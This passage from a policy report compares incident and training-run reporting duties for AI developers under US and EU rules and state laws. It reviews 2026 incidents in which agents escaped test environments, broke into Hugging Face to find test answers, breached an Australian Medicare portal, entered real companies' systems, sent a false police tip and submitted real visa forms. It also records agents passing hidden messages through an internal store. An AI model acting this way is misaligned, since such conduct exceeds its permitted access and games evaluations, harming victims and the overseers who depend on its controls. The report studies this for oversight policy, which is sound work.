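Many other reports had missing or invalid dates, so for roughly one report in six, nobody can tell whether the manufacturer met the deadline. Together with the late reports, these made up nearly 30% of the total (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). The study measures only notification delay, because the 30 days run from the date the manufacturer says it became aware of the event.

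A quarterly summary filed on time would have reached the FDA sooner than any of the 400,000 slowest reports. But summaries might not solve the problem, since a manufacturer that ignores a 30-day limit may ignore a quarterly one too. According to TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*, three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. The FDA could therefore probably remove much of the delay by pursuing a few companies.

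An editorial published with the study argues for relying less on manufacturers. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes its case for active surveillance, in which the regulator looks for problems in data from routine medical care. Shuren made a similar case when he closed the old summary programme. A regulator that searches hospital records for bleeding after stapled surgery doesn't have to wait for a surgeon to complain, or for the manufacturer to decide that the complaint must be reported.

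## Notice before or during large AI training runs

Unlike a device failure, a large training run can be reported before it starts, because the developer has to book thousands of chips for weeks and decide roughly how much computation the run will need. A government with early notice can have testers ready when the model is finished, and can ask before the model exists how the developer will protect it from theft. If the government hears only at release, the developer may already have been using the model internally for months.

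The United States proposed a duty of this kind in 2024 but never brought it into force, while the European Union has one in effect. Both measure a training run by the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) it performs.

### The US proposal of 2024

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, general AI models that could seriously threaten national security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information from industry for national defense. In January 2024 the department surveyed the companies it had identified, and in September its Bureau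 of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024).

A company would have had to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations. It would also have had to report acquiring or building a cluster of linked chips with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster could finish a 10^26-operation run in under 12 days. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. BIS planned to cover those models in a separate survey. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the main thresholds.

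Reports would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and each would have listed the runs and clusters the company planned for the next six months. The due dates were fixed, but the company's plans triggered the duty to report. Each report covered about twice the gap between reports, so any run planned at least 92 days in advance would have appeared in a report before it began. The length of warning could vary a lot, since a run starting on 14 October would have appeared in the April report, six months ahead, while a run starting on 16 October might not have appeared until the July report, 93 days ahead.

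The quarterly notice could be a short email. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover protection against theft and sabotage during training, who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. BIS would keep the notice and answers confidential.

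A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this in each of the seven quarters after its last notice. Like an employer's injury summary showing zero cases, these confirmations would have recorded that there was nothing to report. A company that had never given notice would not have had to send them.

BIS asked for comments on the quarterly schedule, the storage of such sensitive information and the thresholds. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Later evidence has strengthened that objection.

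President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalised the rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the rule only as a proposal. The power to demand reports came from the Defense Production Act, so a later president could revive the scheme without a new law, as long as that act remained in force.

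### The EU's two-week notice

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model that qualifies as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total, a tenth of the US figure. According to the Commission's page on Article 52, the notice is due within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. The developer can argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold.

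The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* reproduces beside the provision, explains that a developer can know this early because training takes considerable planning and the developer has to set aside computing power in advance. The developer can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their average speed and the training time. For example, 40,000 chips that each average 10^15 operations per second perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. They pass 10^25 on the third day and 10^26 on the 29th, so a developer that has booked them for two months should know in advance that the run will pass both.

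If a developer plans a run slightly below the threshold and later decides to train the model further, it is less clear when it knew the model would cross the threshold. In that case, the two weeks should start with the later decision. As with CISA's "reasonable belief" in a cyberattack, the date depends on what people at the company knew, but investigators could check it against chip bookings and internal schedules.

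The Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

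The Act also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published the list, or any count of the notices it has received. In September 2026 it declined to say even which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). With a public list, anyone could notice that a well-known model was missing and ask whether its developer had notified the Commission.

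### One run under both schemes

Suppose the 2024 proposal had become law, and a US developer wants to use the 40,000 chips described above to train a model for sale in Europe. The run will use 2 × 10^26 operations, which takes 58 days. Managers approve it and book the chips on 1 February 2027, and training starts on 1 June. The table gives the latest date each government would first learn of the run, for this case and three variations.

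| Case | European Commission | US Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Managers approve the run on 1 February | 15 February (106 days before the start) | 15 April (47 days before the start) |
| Managers approve it on 20 April instead | 4 May (28 days before the start) | 15 July (44 days after the start) |
| The developer admits to knowing only once the run passes 10^25 operations | 17 June (16 days after the start) | 15 April (47 days before the start) |
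| The run uses only 8 × 10^25 operations | 15 February (106 days before the start) | No notice |

In the first case, if BIS sent its questions on 22 April, the answers would be due on 22 May, ten days before training began. In the second, the managers decide five days after a reporting date, so BIS would not hear of the run until it was about three-quarters finished, and would not be entitled to answers until after it had ended.

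The EU's deadline works better for decisions made at short notice, which may be most decisions in a fast-moving industry. The EU rule's weakness is that a developer can dispute when it knew. The US dates leave less room for that argument, and BIS could easily spot a missed date, at least from a company that had reported before.

Neither scheme requires the developer to wait for a reply before it starts training. The Commission has stronger powers over the model afterwards. In September 2026 its spokesman said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reports.

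### Whether computing power is the right trigger

The best evidence against the US threshold came from Anthropic, one of the leading developers. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's chief architect, wrote on X that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the statement that many used "considerably less" and adds that the figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. The 2024 rule would therefore have required no notice for most of these models.

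The EU's threshold is more likely to have applied to them, although "considerably less" than 10^26 could in principle mean less than 10^25. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may well have used more than 10^26. A notice duty that covered only the largest models would still have been useful, but it would have missed others that were at the frontier when they were released.

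The proposed rule also did not say whether to add together the operations used in different stages of training, whereas the AI Act counts the total. It defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data. A developer that used 7 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a model (the first stage, in which it learns from large amounts of text) and another 7 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning might have reported neither stage.

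A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. BIS noted in 2024 that its threshold was higher than the computation used to train all or virtually all models in use, and it expected to cover more companies as the technology advanced. But if the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026. By 2027 it would need about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. A passage of the AI Act's preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls for adjusting the threshold over time and adding capability benchmarks to address this problem. The Commission's research centre has since published a series of expert reports on the subject, including one on computing thresholds (series announced in European Commission, 2025).

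A regulator can lower the threshold, but each cut brings in more developers whose models are well behind the frontier. BIS would have had at most 15 companies to deal with, few enough to send each its own questions. Computing power is a flawed measure but hard to replace, because the developer knows the amount before the run starts and an auditor can check it afterwards.

### Other triggers

The federal government has moved towards using measured capability to determine which models are covered. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks agencies to use a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks to decide which ones to cover, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers may then give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before they release it to other trusted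 partners, such as infrastructure companies. The scheme is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns that it will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

Governments worry more about what a model can do than about how much computing power was used to train it, but a model can't be tested before it exists, so a notice based on test results can only come during or after training. The tests are also becoming less reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

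Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, could give an earlier signal because developers track it during the run. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A regulator could use the same limits to trigger a notice. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it ignores reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss can have very different abilities.

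A developer also knows its spending in advance, and its accountants already record it. But a fixed sum buys more operations each year as chips improve, and each operation achieves more, so a threshold in dollars would go out of date even faster than one in operations. A dollar threshold would work better if it applied to a company's whole research budget instead of a single run, because a developer could not avoid it by splitting its training into smaller runs.

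Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest something similar in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, with computing time in place of money. Each company would log everything its chips did and publish the share that went to making models more capable. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how it divides its computing power, how much of its AI research AI performs, and how well it oversees its agents' actions. Figures like these change gradually, so they suit a quarterly report. They could show a government that a developer was speeding up, but not that a particular model was about to appear.

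A notice requirement triggered by internal use would cover models that a release-based trigger misses. 机器之心 points out that Anthropic's published charts include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored markedly higher than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Under a rule that required notice only before release, the government might have learned of the November model only when the charts were published.

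It is hard to say when internal use starts, because researchers try out partly trained models throughout a run, and a developer may give a finished model to ten engineers before giving it to a thousand. A workable definition might be the first day the company uses the model for work other than testing it. The developer could find that date in its logs, but it comes after training, so the government would have much less time to prepare than with a notice based on planned computing power. A rule could use both triggers, requiring an early notice of the run and a later one when internal use starts.

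### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes something close to that combination. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but wants US legislation to slow frontier development. The legislation would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model and again when they begin using it internally. It would also require outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block training or use that poses an unacceptable risk.

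The most novel part is a wait, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help make future frontier models more capable. The company could use the model for other work in the meantime, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors, generation after generation, without people understanding the process.

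Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which it may extend, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company has also postponed pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 over safety and security concerns.

A government would need both a wait and a report, because they serve different purposes. Suppose that a developer finishes a model on 1 July 2027 and only has to disclose it in a quarterly report due 15 days after the quarter ends, on 15 October. A 60-day wait would have ended on 30 August and a 90-day wait on 29 September, so the developer could have been using the model to help build its successor for weeks before the government knew the model existed.

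A developer that finished the model on 20 September would report it 25 days later, with 35 days of a 60-day wait left. If models are equally likely to be finished on any day of the quarter, the report arrives during a 60-day wait about half the time, during a 90-day wait about 82% of the time, and never during a 14-day wait. The wait is useful to outside testers only if the developer tells the government on the day it starts. Amodei's risk assessments would come at about the right moments if the law made companies send them to the government promptly.

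Critics mostly object that the wait is too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligent AI by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

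The AI Futures Project's own estimates are similar. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60–90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of three and a half to five months. Lifland welcomes the wait but wants a longer one, along with caps on the computing power companies use for AI research. The two posts' agreement is weak confirmation because both rely on the same forecasting model, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

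The critics judge the 60-day wait by how much it postpones dangerous AI. The wait also gives outsiders twice as long to test a model as Executive Order 14409 does, and the value of that time doesn't depend on the forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a more basic objection, which is that he doubts careful work by developers can make the risks very small. If he is right, two months of testing will not be enough.

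The estimates may also be too generous. Lifland's assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027, but Amodei's wait applies only to a model with significantly greater capabilities. A developer could release a series of small upgrades, none significant by itself, and never have to wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each upgrade with the last model that had completed a wait, but the comparison would rely on tests that METR considers increasingly unreliable.

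Checking whether a company was keeping to the wait would be easier. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record which model each job used and for what purpose, so an auditor could search for research jobs that ran on the new model before its wait ended. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%.

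## Who was told, and when, in the AI incidents of 2026

In five episodes between May and August 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic acted on another organisation's systems without permission. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. All five episodes became public between July and October, but the time it took the people affected to find out varied widely.

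### Hugging Face found the intrusion itself

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The models got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's security staff detected the intrusion, stopped it and published an account in the week of 13 July. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and gave preliminary findings.

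OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity on its own side, but did not know at first where it had led. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. Willison (2026) reconstructs this sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August.

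The intrusion came after an outage at OpenAI on 4 July, so the public heard of it within about two weeks of the event. Other victims had to wait for OpenAI to tell them. On 28 July the company said that its models had also got into four accounts at other online services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It was still notifying the owners. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI also reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, on an unknown date. OpenAI's full report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), came out on 26 August, along with an outside investigation by METR.

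### The Australian Medicare portal

Another OpenAI model had broken into an Australian government website weeks earlier, and OpenAI found out only because of the Hugging Face incident. The experimental model's task was to research how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figure, it gained non-public access to a Medicare statistics site run by Services Australia and read internal files. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company as saying it has found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records.

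The dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order. The breach happened at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it, 83 in all. (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) arrives at 84 days because it counts from 18 June, the date in the United States, to 10 September, the date in Australia.)

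For much of the 54 days, OpenAI was not looking for the breach. After the Hugging Face incident, it began reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and the review was under way by 28 July. OpenAI found the breach two to four weeks after the review began. It also found activity on three other Australian government sites, most of it milder.

The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which Services Australia checked once a day. Staff opened it on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began testing its claims after the weekend. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency. The prime minister's office was told nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker,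 2026) reported the government's public announcement on 24 September. The messages show that government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, apologises for the breach and for the company's response. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before fully briefing the agencies, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings. It also promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company again admitted that it had mishandled the incident (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild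 trust* (2026)).

The first notice was inaccurate despite the delay. The email said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the later statement lists credentials among what the model retrieved. The rules for Form 8-K and for infrastructure operators require an early report followed by updates. Under such a rule, Services Australia would have had an incomplete account weeks sooner, and OpenAI would have had to correct it.

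OpenAI had been much quicker to share preliminary findings about the Hugging Face intrusion, which it published within days of Hugging Face's disclosure. That intrusion was more serious, which may explain the difference. But Hugging Face had also already gone public, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach.

### Gemini and three companies

In May an outside testing company, Irregular, was assessing the hacking ability of Google's Gemini model. The target was supposed to be fictional, but its name matched a real internet domain, and some test environments had internet access by mistake. Gemini got into the protected systems of three real companies. Google says that in each case the model stopped once it determined that the systems were real, and that no damage resulted.

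Google confirmed the episode on 18 September, 110 to 140 days after it happened, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, said then that "we ensured the three entities were made aware". Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), which quotes her, gives no date for that notice or for Google's discovery of the episode. It is also unclear whether Google or Irregular noticed first.

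Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, but they don't say when their count starts. If it starts when Google learned of the intrusions, which is only a guess, then Google learned of them in late July and detection took up about half of the delay.

Google said it had not disclosed the episode because it did not consider it "model misalignment", which roughly means a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) quotes Adkins as saying the model had "acted appropriately". *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) points out that Google was by then one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse.

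Google has a point about the cause, since the testers' errors put real companies within reach. But the three companies still had their systems accessed without authorisation. If a reporting trigger depends on why a model did something, the developer decides whether the trigger has been met, because only the developer has the evidence. Others can more easily check whether there was unauthorised access.

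Bot Mutiny notes that Irregular was also involved in similar incidents with Meta and OpenAI models. A testing company that works for several developers may see a shared fault before any of them does, so requiring testers to report could get the fault reported earlier than requiring each developer to do so separately.

### Anthropic's two cases

The false tip of 18 July reached the Philadelphia police through a public web form. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote, according to ABC News. Anyone can use the form, so the police had little reason to suspect that an AI model had filled it in, and they learned this only when Anthropic told them. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites Engadget's reporting that the tip did not seem to divert police resources.

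In the other case, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, once in May and 19 times in August. The department processed none of the 20 visa applications, all of which were incomplete, and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Hoefer credits Anthropic with reporting the episode to the government, so the company appears to have noticed it before the government did.

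When Anthropic found the applications and when it told the State Department are unknown. The public learned of them on 9 October, at least 131 days after the first application and at least 39 days after the last. The most important missing date is when Anthropic found the May application, because if it did so before August, it had a chance to prevent the other 19. If it found all 20 together, the failure was in detection.

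### The dates side by side

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Gemini test | Philadelphia tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Between 4 and 19 July | 19 June | May, day unknown | 18 July | 1 in May, 19 in August |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, the victim | OpenAI | Google or Irregular | Anthropic | Anthropic, apparently |
| Developer's detection | July, by the 21st | By 12 August | Unknown | 28 September | Unknown |
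| Notice to those affected | Hugging Face already knew | 10 September | Unknown | 7 October | Unknown |
| Notice to a government | EU AI Office, date unknown | 10 September (the victim) | None known | 7 October (the victim) | Unknown (the victim) |
| Publication | Week of 13 July | 24 September | 18 September | 9 October | 9 October |
| Detection delay | 17 days at most | Up to 54 days | Unknown | 72 days | Unknown |
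| Notification delay | None | At least 29 days | Unknown | 9 days | Unknown |
| Event to publication | 15 days at most | 97 days | 110–140 days | 83 days | 131–161 days from the first |

The notification delays in the table are counted until the people affected were told. The entry for Hugging Face is "none" because the company had found the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it, although the owners of the four other accounts had not discovered it by the time OpenAI made contact.

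Only one victim, a technology company with its own security team, is known to have noticed an incident itself. A visa form or police tip from an AI agent looks much like one from a person, and the agency did not notice even the Medicare breach, an actual intrusion, for 83 days. Reports of such events will therefore usually depend on developers searching their own records.

Companies often disclosed incidents after outsiders already knew about them. Hugging Face had already disclosed one incident, a newspaper was about to write about Google, and the Australian government announced the Medicare breach before OpenAI apologised for it. Anthropic published its two cases in its own report.

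### What a shorter deadline could have changed

Only the Medicare breach and the Philadelphia tip have enough dates to separate the delay before detection from the delay between detection and telling the victims. Across the two cases, 164 days passed before the victims were told, and detection took 126 of them, about three-quarters. A legal deadline that runs from discovery can shorten only the other 38 days.

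The table compares different rules for those two cases. The last two rows assume that the developer must also search its agents' records every month, whether or not it has noticed anything, and finish within 15 days of the month's end. They also assume that the search would have found the event. No current law is known to have required notice of either event. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the incidents clearly met the definition in the state laws on frontier AI.

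| Rule | Medicare: days from breach to notice | Philadelphia: days from tip to notice |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 83 | 81 |
| Notice within 15 days of discovery | 69 | 81 |
| Notice within 72 hours of discovery | 57 | 75 |
| Notice within 24 hours of discovery | 55 | 73 |
| Monthly search, same notification delay as before | 55 | 37 |
| Monthly search and notice within 72 hours | 29 | 31 |

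A 15-day deadline would not have helped the Philadelphia police, because Anthropic took only nine days. A 72-hour deadline would have saved six of the 81 days, and the monthly search alone would have saved 44. For the Medicare breach, a 72-hour deadline would have saved 26 days and the monthly search 28.

The figures for the search are optimistic. OpenAI's review took two to four weeks, so 15 days may be too short for a company to check billions of runs. A search also finds only what its designers think to look for, and OpenAI began looking for this kind of event after Hugging Face had shown it an example. A quarterly search with the same 15 days would have found the June breach just as soon, but it would have found the July tip only by 15 October, after Anthropic had found it.

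A day of notification delay can matter more than a day of detection delay. Between 12 August and 10 September, OpenAI knew of an open flaw in a government website that somebody else could have used, but the agency that could fix it did not. A short deadline limits how long a developer can keep such a warning to itself. In the Medicare case, that period was only about a third of the total delay, but a 72-hour rule would still have been worth having.

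Reporting deadlines for developers do not affect how recipients handle the reports. Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw after the email arrived, nearly as long as the six days a 72-hour rule would have saved in Philadelphia. Some of that time went to necessary checking, but some was lost to an unread inbox and a weekend, even though the agency has a cyber security centre that works around the clock. A constantly monitored contact point would have removed most of the waiting at little cost.

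Both calculations also rely on discovery dates that the developers supplied. The Philadelphia date can only have come from Anthropic. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach *by* 12 August, so it may have known some days earlier. If so, the notification delay was longer than 29 days and a legal deadline would have mattered more. Event dates on Form 8-K have the same problem, because a firm that must report within a fixed time of discovery also records the discovery date.

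### Warning signs before July

OpenAI's models had been getting around their limits for weeks before they reached Hugging Face. According to Willison's timeline, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave files in an internal software store on 8 May, and other agents later used the store to exchange messages. Agents first gained indirect access to the internet on 26 May. On 4 July their activity overloaded the store and caused an outage. OpenAI then fixed the flaw they had used and deleted the messages, but the agents later reached Hugging Face through a different flaw. OpenAI's technical report covers the earlier events in a section on activity before the incident.

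*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of these signs. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI therefore detected the 26 May escape almost immediately, and described it in the conference talk 71 days later.

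As far as is known, the escape was only a near miss. The table gives the date by which a regulator would have heard of it under each duty, if the duty had covered near misses and OpenAI had recognised this one the day it happened.

| Duty | Report due |
|---|---|
| Notice within 72 hours | 29 May |
| Notice within 15 days | 10 June |
| Monthly report, due 15 days after the month ends | 15 June |
| Quarterly report, due 15 days after the quarter ends | 15 July |
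| Quarterly report, due after 40 days, as for Form 10-Q | 9 August |

A quarterly report would have come too late to help. Even a faster version of it was due the same week Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. A monthly report would have arrived 19 days before the outage, enough time for a regulator to ask questions, and a notice within 72 hours would have arrived 36 days before it.

Whether a monthly report would have included the escape depends on what the form asked. If it asked about incidents that had harmed somebody, OpenAI could honestly have reported none. If it asked for "significant" failures of control, the answer would have depended on the judgement of people who had just seen the escape and decided to carry on. A narrower question, such as whether any model had reached the internet from an environment meant to prevent it, leaves less room for judgement. The escape of 26 May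 would clearly count under that wording, but the files of 8 May would not. An agent leaving files where it shouldn't looks like an ordinary software fault, and a developer probably sees many of those.

A report due on 15 June might have helped OpenAI more than the regulator. Each sign was easy to dismiss when it appeared, and the report would have made somebody put May's events in one list and sign it. The regulator would still have had to pick out one entry and act on it within about three weeks, which the FDA did not do in years of receiving summary reports on surgical staplers.

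## Incident and periodic duties on AI developers in the United States

Three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report dangerous incidents. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no equivalent law, so federal demands for such reports have relied on pressure from the White House.

### California's four duties

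California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires incident reports and imposes three duties that apply even if nothing has gone wrong.

- **Incident reports.** A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
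- **Summaries every three months.** A large developer must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally.
- **A yearly review.** A large developer must publish a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and review it at least once a year. It has 30 days to publish any material change, with its reasons.
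- **A report with each new model.** Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model, a developer must publish its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

All four duties concern frontier models, which SB 53 defines as general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law explicitly counts every stage of training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, unlike the 2024 federal proposal, which used the same figure. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

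If most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, as its chief architect wrote in December, the four duties don't apply to them, however capable they are. The law only encourages developers to report incidents that involve smaller models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions. It has to consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, and whether outsiders can check.

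The three-monthly summary is the state's main regular source of information about unreleased models, because the release report is due only when a model is released. But the duty is loose. A developer that made no assessment in the period has nothing to summarise and doesn't have to say so, and any developer can replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" just by telling the office in writing.

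The state's incident report form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't have to include the date the developer discovered the incident, although the 15-day deadline runs from then. A reader could therefore work out the total delay but not whether the developer met the deadline. The developer may send a corrected report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. SB 53 also doesn't require the developer to tell the people or organisations affected.

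A large developer that breaks any of these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no penalty under the clause if it doesn't.

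### The four limbs of the definition

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any one of four things:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Somebody dies or suffers bodily injury because of a loss of control over a frontier model.
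4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The second and fourth limbs rely on a further definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

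- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The first three limbs apply only after harm has occurred, so SB 53 would not require a developer to report the theft of the weights of even the most capable model unless someone was hurt as a result. Only the fourth limb covers near misses.

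This also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose an agent takes control of a dam's gates and a flood is hours away. Nobody has been hurt yet, so the first and third limbs don't apply, and the second probably doesn't either. The law would then require a warning only if the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth limb describes. Any reasonable developer would call the police anyway, but the 24-hour duty ought to cover cases like this, where a warning is most useful.

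Employees can tell the state about dangers that the developer doesn't have to report. SB 53 protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they tell the Attorney General that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from such a risk, even if no one has been hurt.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) copy California's definition almost word for word. They differ mainly in their reporting deadlines and in what they add to the periodic duties.

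| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | The same | The same |
| Clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
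| Clock if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
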